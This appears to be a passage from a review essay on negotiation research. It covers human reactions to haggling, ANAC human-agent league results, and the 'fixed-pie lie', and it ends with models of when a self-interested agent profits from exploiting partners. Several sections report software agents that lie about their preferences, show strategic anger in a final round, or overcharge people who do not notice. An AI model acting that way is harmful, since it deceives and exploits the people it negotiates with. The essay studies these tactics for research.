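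Even a small effect can cancel out what the employer gains by haggling. In the first experiment, each correct string was worth 5 points to the employer, so the missing 9.5 strings lost the employer 47.5 points. An employer who would otherwise have paid 250 points would have to bargain the wage down by 19% to break even.

But the experiments compare haggling with not haggling, rather than a bad deal with a good one, and most people in both groups ended up with the same wage. Some negotiators settled for less than 250, often because they had asked for less, which allows a rough check on whether worse terms led to less work. In the five experiments where wages varied, a person's wage had no significant effect on how much work they did. The check is weak because few people got much less than 250, and those who did were not a random group. Still, if poor terms were the reason people slacked off,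 some sign of it should have appeared.

Hart and Schweitzer attribute the drop in effort to a sense of conflict. Negotiators were more likely to see the employer as a competitor, and people who saw the employer this way did less work. However, participants were asked about this after the task, so some may have described the employer as a competitor to excuse having done little. The experiments do rule out some simpler explanations. In the last experiment, for example, people with a fixed wage wrote extra essays beforehand and so spent longer in the study than the negotiators, but they still did more work.

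The fifth experiment is evidence against using subjective value to predict later behavior. Some parties negotiated three issues, with room for trades that would help both, while others received a fixed contract. Those who negotiated rated the process higher (3.31 against 2.87 out of 7) and felt they had more power over the terms. Their feelings about the process alone would have suggested that they would do more work, but they completed 19% less than those with a fixed contract.

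All of this work lasted a few minutes and didn't affect anyone's career. An employee who hopes for a promotion, or a supplier who wants another order, has a reason to do the job well that the participants lacked. But a resentful supplier also has months to cut corners.

People can also hide their retaliation. *Beyond negotiated outcomes* describes two studies of negotiators whose opponents expressed anger. When the two sides had equal power, negotiators made concessions to an angry opponent but secretly sabotaged them, and feeling mistreated helped explain the sabotage. In the second study, negotiators with little power made larger concessions to an angry, powerful opponent and also retaliated secretly.

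A party that has no alternative may therefore return, agree to poor terms again and retaliate where nobody can see it. Someone who counted only completed deals would conclude that the relationship was healthy. A utility score based on the agreed terms would also leave out the damage, because it is calculated as if both sides deliver what they promised.

### A reputation for claiming value

Exploitation can also affect people who have never dealt with the winner. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) randomly paired relative novices with more experienced negotiators and had them negotiate by email. They told half the novices that their counterpart was an expert at claiming value, or getting as large a share as possible. The reputation was made up, so any effect came from the novices' beliefs rather than their counterparts' past behavior.

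Novices who had heard about their counterpart's tough reputation judged that person's intentions more harshly. They put more effort into claiming value for themselves and less into finding trades that would help both sides, so the pairs achieved lower joint gains. Experienced negotiators normally got more utility for themselves than the novices did, but those with the tough reputation lost this advantage.

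Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that a tough negotiator can lose by being known as one. Random assignment makes the causal claim fairly strong, but only for the last step, from reputation to loss. The researchers gave the experts a reputation without requiring them to exploit anybody. In most real cases, a previous counterpart would first have to feel exploited and tell others. Such information did not spread in the labor markets that Brown and colleagues studied, where only the employer concerned learned what a worker had done.

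A bad reputation may last. According to a commentary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, people look for behavior that fits the image they already have of someone and discount behavior that does not. A negotiator who exploited a few counterparts and then became more generous might therefore still face defensive counterparts for some time.

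## What happens when a software agent bargains with the same person several times?

The experiments with people suggest that how one side treats the other can affect their next negotiation. ANAC began testing this with software agents in 2018, when each agent in its human-agent league negotiated with the same person three times. The organisers had hoped that repeated negotiation would reward agents that people liked. The top agent won by giving people a good deal first and taking a better one for itself afterwards.

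### The first league, with one negotiation each

ANAC started the Human-Agent League in 2017. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes five entrants and the organisers' baseline agent, Pinocchio. About 25 people in the United States negotiated with each agent for ten minutes. The organisers recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

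The two sides had to divide 14 items of four kinds. Both valued the largest group of items most but valued two of the smaller groups differently, so they could gain by trading. If they reached no deal, each side received a minimum number of points, its reservation value. People could make offers, state their preferences, pick messages from a menu and show emotions.

The league had separate prizes for an agent's points and for its likeability. To measure likeability, the organisers asked people, on a scale from 1 to 7, how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. These questions overlap with subjective value.

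The two agents with the most points used deception and aggression. LyingAgent pretended to want the same items as the person, so it could give up items it hardly valued as if they were real concessions. It earned 9.64 points more than Pinocchio. Agent Cena opened by demanding 90% of the value and made angry remarks, and it earned 6.86 points more than Pinocchio. The agent Wotan was the best-liked entrant, although people liked Pinocchio more.

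People generally liked an agent less when it took a larger share of the points. LyingAgent's likeability did not fall as its share rose, because it persuaded people that they were getting a fair deal when the split was actually closer to 70/30.

Mell and colleagues argued that people who have a choice rarely go back to an opponent they dislike. They suggested that tactics like Cena's and LyingAgent's might backfire in repeated negotiations, with scores "plummeting in later rounds".

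### Three negotiations with the same agent

*The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the second league, which had ten entrants. Each person now had three seven-minute negotiations with the same agent, all worth the same total number of points. Each agent again faced about 25 people, and nobody met more than one agent.

This time, the organisers awarded prizes only for an agent's own total points over the three rounds. They reasoned that an agent that angered someone in the first round would earn fewer points in the second and third, so its total would already include any benefit of being liked. They kept the likeability questions for research.

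This reasoning also applies to the usual argument for joint utility. If exploiting people reduces what an agent gains later, its own utility over a long enough relationship will include that loss, without a separate joint score. But that works only if the other side can react as it would in real life. People in the league could reject offers, bargain harder or let the clock run out, but they could not switch to another agent. Mell and colleagues mention partner choice as a possible topic for future competitions. An agent could also exploit people in the third round without losing anything later, because that round was the last.

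| Points per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist (winner) | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 | 89.7 |
| Average of all agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 77.0 |
| Emma (last) | 25.4 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 68.4 |

The third-round figures for Equalist and Emma are the total minus the first two rounds. The published averages for all agents do not add up exactly.

Equalist averaged 89.72 points, compared with 72.82 for Pinocchio. It also finished significantly ahead of the runner-up, XDS, which looked for deals that would benefit both sides. The average agent scored slightly higher in the later rounds than in the first. Neither Cena nor LyingAgent took part, so the league did not test what would happen to them. Emma's score fell sharply after round one, but that could have had causes other than resentment.

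### Why did people like some agents more?

Across 240 people, the agent tended to be less likeable when it had a larger lead. It tended to be more likeable when the two sides had more "joint points", which here means the sum of their points, not the product.

These two findings may have the same cause. A person's own points are half the difference between the joint points and the agent's lead, so they rise with the joint points and fall as the lead grows. For example, if the two sides have 50 points together and the agent leads by 10, the person has 20. If people liked an agent more when they earned more, both correlations would follow. One of the likeability questions also asks about satisfaction with the agreement, which strengthens the link between a person's points and likeability.

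A third finding is harder to explain this way. A large lead for the agent went with low likeability only when joint points were high. The paper's results section reports a positive correlation between winning and likeability when joint points were low, but its discussion reports none.

Mell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People who have found few good trades may not realise they are losing, or they may care less about an uneven split when the two sides have created little value together. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and the agents differed in many ways besides their scores.

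### How Equalist won

A team at Bar-Ilan University in Israel designed Equalist, an agent that tried to trade favours between negotiations. In the first round, it offered the person a very good deal in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second round. In the third round, it bargained hard.

Equalist lost little by doing the favour. Its first-round score was only 0.3 points below the average agent's, and its second-round score was 9.4 points above average. The third round gives a rough idea of what Equalist could score without a favour in either direction, though the earlier exchange may have affected it. Compared with that round, Equalist scored 4.6 points lower in the first round and 7.0 points higher in the second.

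Mell and colleagues suggest that people understood they owed Equalist something but had trouble keeping track of how much. They also say the strategy did not seem to make Equalist less likeable. Its high total therefore came partly from goodwill, as the organisers intended, and partly from people repaying too much. An agent's own score over several rounds does not show how much came from each.

Joint utility calculated for each deal would be a misleading score for this strategy in another way. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and an agent trades favours as follows.

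| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's utility | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Person's utility | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Product for the deal | 0.255 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.275 |

An agent that always reached 0.55 for both sides would have a product of 0.303 in every round, so it would score higher than the agent that trades favours. Yet the person averages 0.55 with either agent, and the agent that trades favours does better for itself. Multiplying the two sides' averages gives 0.33 for trading favours and 0.30 for the even deals, which ranks the agents correctly. The average of the products does not account for one deal making up for another, as also happens when two parties take turns winning.

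These utilities are only an illustration. Mell and colleagues say that the real Equalist ended up with more than its fair share. Measuring how much people lost as a result would require their points from all three rounds.

### What if the agent does not return the favour?

The league's agents differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of favours. *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2015) had tested favours in a more controlled experiment using Colored Trails, a game in which players exchange coloured chips to move across a board. The analysis covered 167 people who passed the attention checks.

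Each person played five rounds with one agent. In the first four, the agent made a single offer that the person could accept or reject. In the fifth, the person made the offer, and the agent always accepted it. The table shows the points at stake in the first four rounds, with the person's points first.

| Rounds | Offer from an agent that returns favours | Offer from an agent that does not | No deal |
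|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 32 | 1 and 32 | 2 and 8 |
| 2 and 4 | 32 and 1 | 4 and 8 | 8 and 2 |

If the person accepts the first offer, the person loses only 1 point and the agent gains 24. If the agent then returns the favour, each side has 33 points after two rounds, compared with 10 if they never agree. Mell and colleagues call this Pareto efficiency over time, because they treat the two rounds as a single deal.

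The Nash product doesn't work well for such an exchange if one calculates it separately for each deal. In round one, the person ends up 1 point below their reservation value, so a researcher following the usual rule would exclude the deal. But over two rounds, both sides end up 23 points better off than they would have been without a deal.

Some agents asked for favours explicitly, with messages such as "I hope you can accept this deal as a favor to me", while others used neutral language. Within each group, some agents made generous offers in rounds two and four and others did not, which gave four types of agent.

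Only 73 of the 167 people accepted the first offer. Among them, those whose agent had asked for favours were more likely to complete a second exchange in rounds three and four. But when an agent had asked for a favour and not returned it, people were much less likely to accept its offer in round three. The poor offer alone did not explain this, and people seem to have been punishing the agent for breaking a promise.

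In this game, breaking the promise was usually a bad idea for the agent too. By not returning the favour, it could gain at most 7 points in round two (8 instead of 1), and only 1 point if the person rejected the poor offer. If the person then refused the next request, the agent lost 24 points. So even in the best case, breaking the promise benefited the agent over those two rounds only if it reduced the chance of the person accepting the next request by less than 7/24, or 29 percentage points. The result depends on the large gains from trading favours, and Mell and colleagues caution that avoiding the losses from betrayal may not always justify early generosity.

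In the fifth round, people who had heard requests for favours proposed deals worth a combined 25.03 points out of a possible 32, compared with 22.19 for the others. The difference appeared whether or not the agent had returned the favours, perhaps because the requests had made people look for useful trades. People kept 1.83 of the extra points, leaving about 1 for the agent.

Agents that had made generous offers received more in the fifth round than those that had not. People had nothing to gain from generosity by then, because the game was about to end and the agent would accept any offer. This is good evidence that people reward or punish past treatment even when doing so brings them no further benefit.

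*Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation*, a follow-up by Mell, Lucas and colleagues, added 146 participants from India. Trust depended on whether the agent's actions matched its words. The Indian participants accepted more offers than the Americans. They may have been more suspicious of an agent that broke its promises, but they were also more willing to accept deals to avoid a loss, so someone who accepts another deal may still distrust the agent.

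The agent that won the 2020 league, which again consisted of three negotiations, also used favours. It waits to ask for one until the person has revealed some preferences (Chawla and Lucas, 2020, *Pilot*). It can then propose a complete deal that benefits it greatly, instead of claiming a single valuable item. To return the favour, it starts with a reasonable offer and gives up three more items. Chawla and Lucas warn that asking for favours can backfire with selfish people.

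Pilot also takes advantage of the relationship having a known end. It shows moderate emotions in the first two negotiations to keep the relationship healthy. In the third and last, it shows anger whenever the person rejects an offer, to try to get a better deal. This would be riskier if a fourth negotiation followed.

### Do tough agents make people more willing to deceive?

Tough treatment may also change how a person negotiates with others. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) first reported an experiment on this. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analysed the experiment in more detail, along with two surveys.

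The 190 participants imagined that they had bought a software agent to negotiate for them. They rated 17 tactics from 1 (they would never let the agent use it) to 7 (they certainly would). They then spent ten minutes negotiating with an agent that supposedly represented another participant, and rated the tactics again.

Some people faced a tough agent that demanded nearly everything at first and made concessions slowly. Others faced a fair agent that divided the items more evenly. Each kind had a polite and a rude version, and none of the agents lied.

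| | Tough agents | Fair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average points | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| Person's average points | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Sum | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Product of averages | 904 | 961 |
| Approval of deception before | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| Approval of deception after | 4.32 | 3.99 |

The tough agents earned 14% more for themselves than the fair ones. People lost almost exactly what the agents gained, so the sum of the two sides' utilities was only 1% lower, but the product was 6% lower.

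The approval ratings combine ratings of lying, withholding information and using negative emotions to manipulate the other side. They rose after people negotiated with tough agents and fell after fair ones. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, and so was the fall by itself, but the rise was not. The experiment is at least as much evidence that fair treatment makes people less willing to deceive as that tough treatment makes them more willing. The people who met tough agents also started with lower ratings, so some of the apparent change may be due to chance.

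The effect was clearer for outright lying. Approval rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after people negotiated with tough agents and changed little after they negotiated with fair ones, from 3.96 to 3.84. An agent's rudeness made no reliable difference. The results held after the researchers accounted for the points the agent had earned, which suggests that people were not just taking revenge for a bad score.

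The experiment measured what people would allow their agents to do but did not test what those agents then did. If people acted on their new attitudes, they would harm whoever negotiated with them next. A score based on the first negotiation would not include that harm, whether it measured the agent's own utility or everyone's.

### Agents that adapt to a particular person

ANAC tried out a new human-agent league in August 2025 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, where attendees negotiated against software agents. According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), the results page showed a figure called "welfare", the sum of the agent's and the person's utilities.

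Other recent work aims to improve how agents predict a particular opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a language-model agent that uses a second model to simulate its opponent, based on their negotiation history. In uncertain cases, the second model is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent. That assumption might not predict a resentful person's behavior well, but the opponents in this work were other software agents.

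Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation with people in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*. Sixty-six university students in Türkiye each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot about a shared holiday. The robot used a camera to estimate how pleasant and how intense the person's emotions were. It tended to hold firm if these estimates rose on balance and to concede if they fell.

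The robot used a fixed model of facial expressions in one negotiation. In the other, it used a model that had learned from the person's face during a six-minute practice session and kept learning during the negotiation. About half the students met the learning version first.

| | Fixed model | Learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's utility | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Person's utility | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the Nash point | 0.12 | 0.11 |
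| Share of the person's moves that were concessions | 28% | 37% |

The robot's gain and the increase in people's concessions were statistically significant, but the other two differences were not. The robot did slightly better with no clear loss for the person, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.03. In exploratory comparisons, people rated the learning version as more convincing and more attentive to their emotions.

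The advantage was also less certain than it appears from the averages. In the students' first negotiations, the robot averaged 0.75 with the learning model and 0.74 with the fixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each person met the robot twice, but the experiment did not test whether good treatment brings people back. All the students completed both negotiations, and the questionnaire did not ask whether they would want another. The robot learned about people's faces rather than about favours or grudges. Keskin and colleagues plan longer studies of buyers and sellers who keep dealing with each other.

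## Can a utility score miss how the other side feels about a deal?

A simulator calculates joint utility from both parties' true utility functions, but negotiators normally know only their own. How they feel about a deal depends on what they believe each side got and how the other side behaved, so they can be content with a bad deal or resent a good one. This makes joint utility an unreliable way to judge whether a relationship is healthy.

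### Lying about priorities

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analysed how a negotiator can take most of the value and still seem fair. In its main example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5, while the woman values each apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, the woman can take two apples and the man the rest, so that each gets fruit they value at $20.

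Now suppose the woman says she likes all fruit equally. The fruit then seems to be worth $30 to each of them, and any three pieces look like a fair half. She offers the man the oranges and keeps the apples. He gets $15 and believes she gets the same, but she gets $30.

Gratch and colleagues describe a "fixed-pie lie," in which a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the other side and so hides any trade that would help both. People tend to believe the lie because they often assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want.

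The lie works best when the liar already knows the other side's priorities. Gratch and colleagues examined all 14,400 combinations of priorities for two parties dividing five goods, where each party values its favourite good at 5 points, the next at 4 and so on. They assumed that the other side is truthful and accepts any deal that looks fair and efficient. Lying never made the liar worse off. When the parties could divide each good into parts, lying always helped unless both had the same priorities, and the deceived party always got exactly half of its maximum score.

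The table shows the fruit example and a case with five divisible goods that the parties rank in opposite order. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Deal | Liar's utility | Other side's utility | Sum | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, both honest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Fruit, with the lie | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Five goods, both honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Five goods, with the lie | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.43 |

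The lie lowers joint utility in the five-goods example but raises it in the fruit example, where the woman gains 50% and the man loses only 25%. An honest arbitrator maximizing the Nash product would choose the same division of the fruit as the liar. Joint utility counts the deceived party's loss, but a large enough gain for the liar can outweigh it. The lower of the two utilities falls in both examples.

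### Do people fall for it?

To find out, Gratch and colleagues asked 75 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, to imagine negotiating over a basket of fruit. Each person read a scripted conversation that ended with an offer, then decided whether to accept it. Every person got the same offer, which gave them half of what the fruit seemed to be worth. The scripts differed only in what the opponent revealed about its own preferences. People gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

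| What the opponent revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences (the fixed-pie lie) | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

People accepted the liar's offer more often than the same offer from either of the other opponents, and they considered it fairer. The differences in satisfaction and trust were not statistically significant.

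Everyone who accepted got the same deal, so a utility score for completed deals would be identical in all three groups. If refusals counted as 0, average joint utility would be about 1.5 times as high for the liar as for the honest opponent. But the honest opponent was greedy too and openly asked for the larger share. No honest opponent offered an even split, so the experiment does not show that lying beats fair dealing. The groups were also small, and nobody had anything at stake.

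In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017), people negotiated directly with a lying agent. The agent won more points and still seemed fair and honest, much like LyingAgent in the first human-agent league. A second study tested how far such agents could push for more. They gained a lot in the short term but left people unhappy and unsatisfied. The lie can therefore hide a moderate loss, but it did not keep people content when the agents demanded more.

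### Losing because of a weaker agent

People can also lose without noticing even when nobody lies to them. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which software agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and haggled with the others in ordinary language, without consulting its owner.

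Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed. After the trading, they rated their results from all four runs, still without knowing which run was real.

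| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | No |

People with the weaker model clearly got worse terms. On a typical deal, they lost about 12% or 13% of the average market price of $20.05. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates could be somewhat too high, because they come only from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

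The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 is fair and each end is unfair to one side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With so few people, the satisfaction figures are also compatible with Opus raising satisfaction by about 0.7 points. An average fairness rating near 4 can hide complaints, because ratings of deals that seem unfair to the buyer cancel out ratings of those that seem unfair to the seller. Still, the difference in prices was large enough to detect, while any dissatisfaction was too small to show up in the survey.

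A sum of utilities would also miss much of this loss, because a higher price mostly moves value from the buyer to the seller.

### Good terms that people dislike

The opposite error occurs when a deal scores well but a party is unhappy with it, possibly because of how the other side behaved. In the fruit basket experiment, some people faced an opponent that asked about their preferences but revealed nothing about its own. Its offer was worth half of everything the person could have won, and refusing it meant no deal, yet 44% refused. Only 12% refused the same offer from the opponent that lied.

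Gratch and colleagues conclude that people expect a fair exchange of information as well as a fair offer. Another explanation is that people suspected the silent opponent of secretly gaining more. That suspicion would be somewhat surprising if they made the usual assumption that the two sides' interests were opposed, because the offer would then have looked like an even split. The researchers did not check what people assumed.

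A utility function can also misrepresent what a person wants. When an agent negotiates for a real person, someone has to estimate the function, usually from very little information. This problem doesn't arise in simulated tournaments, where the function fully defines an agent's preferences.

The interviews for Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An additive utility function would score this purchase as a success because he evidently liked that snowboard, but a second one is worth much less to someone who already has the first.

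Another employee told Claude that the other traders were coworkers, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". A score based on prices would leave out that wish. An agent that got this employee an excellent price by haggling could have made the employee unhappy.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood their owners. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's.

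The agent and its owner agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ranked roughly 27 pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners.

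Errors like these add up when a score depends on several people. Suppose two agents considering a book swap must each judge whether their owner would prefer the other book. If each is right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right only 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). A joint utility based on the agents' estimates could therefore be high even though one owner would rather have kept their original book.

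The 61% figure does not measure how serious the mistakes were. Confusing a reader's fourth and fifth choices matters little, but confusing the first and last could ruin the swap. Owners may also blame a bad choice on their own agent rather than on the person on the other side, in which case it would do little harm to the relationship.

### Adding feelings to the score

One response is to include the relationship in the utility function. Ghalayini and Deeb (2021) propose this in *Utility Measurement in Integrative Negotiation* for negotiations in which neither side knows the other's utility function. In their example, a contractor accepts a bad deal from a tough negotiator, then makes up for the loss by doing lower-quality work. Their adjusted function is meant to reveal such cases, as well as those in which a party in a strong position takes as much as it can.

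They add the relationship under two headings, decision utility and experienced utility. In economics, decision utility usually means how much people value an outcome when they choose it, and experienced utility means how satisfying it turns out to be. The distinction fits the snowboard well, because a second snowboard is of little use despite its high value on paper.

Adding feelings to the score risks rewarding deception. Suppose a researcher scores the other side's result as the average of its utility and its fairness rating, with the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This formula is simpler than a full relationship measure, but it shows the problem. In the fruit experiment, the offer was worth 0.50 to the person in every group.

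| Opponent | Utility of the offer | Fairness rating, from 0 to 1 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Honest but greedy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The liar now scores higher for offering the same fruit. An agent trained to maximise the combined score would learn that it can raise the score by giving people more or by misleading them about what they are getting, and that misleading them means giving up less.

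Reporting feelings separately from utility reveals mismatches that a single combined number would hide. If people are content despite low utility, a researcher can check whether the agent deceived them or had an advantage they did not see. If they are unhappy despite high utility, the process may have been unpleasant or the utility function may be wrong.

Separate ratings still do not predict everything people will do, as one of Hart and Schweitzer's experiments on effort showed. Ratings taken right after a deal also cannot reflect anything people discover later.

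### What happens if people find out?

A different response is to leave feelings out and rely on utilities calculated from true preferences. An agent then gets no credit for making a bad deal look good, and the other side's loss counts even if no one has noticed it. The argument for this is strongest if hidden losses tend to come to light and damage the relationship. But this approach doesn't penalize deception itself, and the fruit example shows that joint utility can rise when an agent lies.

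Gratch and colleagues describe two ways a fixed-pie lie could be exposed. The man could propose the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and the woman takes the oranges. Because she falsely claimed to like all fruit equally, she must either accept fruit she has no use for or go back on what she said, which would harm her reputation for honesty. A company that tells different lies to different customers also risks being caught if the customers compare notes. Gratch and colleagues did not test these arguments.

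In their experiment, people who knew the opponent's real preferences accepted the same offer 58% of the time instead of 88%. This gives a hint about how people might react to discovering a lie after a deal, but these participants learned the truth before deciding, and from an honest opponent. Someone who finds out afterward can no longer refuse the deal and may also be angry about the lie.

The closest evidence comes from the repeated game with coloured chips, in which people punished agents that had not returned a favour. But they were reacting to a broken promise, which was obvious by the next round, rather than to a lie about priorities.

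*Deception and reciprocity* describes a laboratory experiment on how people respond to unkind treatment. The less people had received in the first stage, the more often they lied to the other person afterwards. They seemed to feel some moral reluctance to lie for their own benefit, but the researchers found no such reluctance when people lied out of spite, at their own expense. A party that feels badly treated may therefore stay in the relationship and start deceiving the other side. The participants could see that their payment was low, so the experiment does not show how they would react to a loss they had only just discovered.

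Project Deal could have provided more direct evidence, but Anthropic did not tell the employees how the runs differed until they had completed the survey. Their ratings therefore do not reflect any reaction to learning that a weaker model had represented them. The run that counted used Opus for everyone, so nobody lost money because of a weaker model.

The reaction may also depend on what people consider normal. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association's code of conduct forbids lawyers to misrepresent facts but does not treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, because some exaggeration is expected. A lawyer who discovers that a counterpart exaggerated may mind less than a customer who believed what an agent said.

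## When does a self-interested agent gain by leaving more for the other side?

Whether a self-interested agent gains by leaving more for its partner depends on how much it gives up in each deal and how many extra deals it gets in return.

### How many extra deals make up for a smaller share?

A simple model can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an agent treats the same partner the same way every time they deal. Over the whole relationship, it can expect:

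long-run utility = own utility per deal × expected number of deals

The number of deals depends on how the agent treats its partner. In the hotel experiment, the team that exploited Agent Smith averaged a utility of 0.97, and the team that conceded faster averaged 0.68. Since 0.97 / 0.68 is about 1.43, conceding faster gives the agent more total utility only if it brings more than 1.43 times as many deals.

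The same comparison works with the probability that a partner returns. If that probability is r after each deal, the expected number of deals, including the first, is 1 / (1 − r). A fairly treated partner that returns with probability 0.8 makes five deals on average, which gives the fairer team 5 × 0.68, or 3.4. The exploiting team does better only if its partner returns with probability above about 0.71.

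| Chance that a fairly treated partner returns | Expected deals | Exploitation pays if an exploited partner's chance of returning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.93 |

If fairly treated partners seldom return, a team loses almost nothing by exploiting them. In a long relationship, a small drop in how often the partner returns can cancel the gain from exploitation. If a fairly treated partner would return 95% of the time, a drop of just over two percentage points is enough. The experiments with people were far too small to detect a drop of that size.

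The model doesn't account for agents caring less about later deals, which gives them more reason to exploit. If each deal is worth 90% as much as the one before, the break-even probability in the third row falls from 0.71 to 0.67. The model also leaves out that a resentful partner may come back but bargain harder or do poor work, so exploitation can reduce the agent's later gains even if the number of deals stays the same.

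### When does the product measure long-run utility?

If the number of deals is proportional to the other side's utility from each deal, an agent's long-run utility is proportional to the product of the two sides' utilities per deal. The agent therefore maximizes its own long-run utility by maximizing this product.

No other response has this effect in general. For example, two deals have the same product of utilities if one is worth 0.40 to the agent and 0.60 to its partner, and the other is worth 0.80 and 0.30. The agent earns twice as much per deal from the second, so the two are equally good for the agent in the long run only if halving the partner's utility also halves the number of deals.

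In the hotel experiment, the hotel's estimated utility was 0.51 with the fairer team and 0.04 with the exploiting one. Using the product to measure a team's long-run utility therefore assumes that fairer treatment leads to roughly twelve times as many deals, though the published averages are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 14. The fairer team would need only 1.43 times as many deals to come out ahead in the long run, so the product can greatly overestimate the hotel's response and still rank the teams correctly.

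The assumption cannot hold in a short relationship. If a fairly treated hotel makes five deals, an exploited one would have to make about 0.4, but it has already made one. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues' joint utility is even harder to justify as a measure of the team's long-run interest, because it includes a factor for each of the three friends. It would measure that interest correctly only if the number of deals also rose with the square of the friends' own utility.

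Partners could respond in many other ways. The table below assumes that the two sides divide a fixed value of 1, so anything the agent leaves for its partner reduces its own share.

| How the partner responds | Best share to leave | Agent's long-run utility | With an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes five deals regardless | 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Makes deals in proportion to its share (10 × share) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
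| Makes five deals if it gets at least 0.30, otherwise one | 0.30 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Returns with probability 0.9 × share | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Returns with probability 0.9 × square root of share | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.38 |

If a partner will stop dealing with the agent below some threshold, the agent has a reason to leave enough to keep the partner, but no more. Suppose the hotel stops dealing with the friends if it gets less than 0.25. The friends can give the hotel its ideal payment date, which is worth 0.30 to it, and keep everything else, which is worth 0.88 to them on average. Maximizing the product of the two sides' utilities would mean giving the hotel much more.

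In the fourth row, a partner that gets less is less likely to return, but the agent still does best by taking everything. Leaving the partner more lengthens the relationship, but not by enough to make up for the agent's smaller share. The usual argument for joint utility assumes that exploited partners are more reluctant to return. Even if they are, that alone does not mean a self-interested agent should leave them more.

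### What repeated games make possible

The model treats the partner's response as fixed, but real partners also choose strategies. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Negotiating using rewards* (Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues, 2007) applies the game to bargaining by treating a concession as cooperation and exploitation as defection. The table shows the usual points, with the first player's listed first.

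| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| First player defects | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* explains that if the game may continue, players can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and always defects after that. A player that defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is at least as good when the chance of another round is 50% or more.

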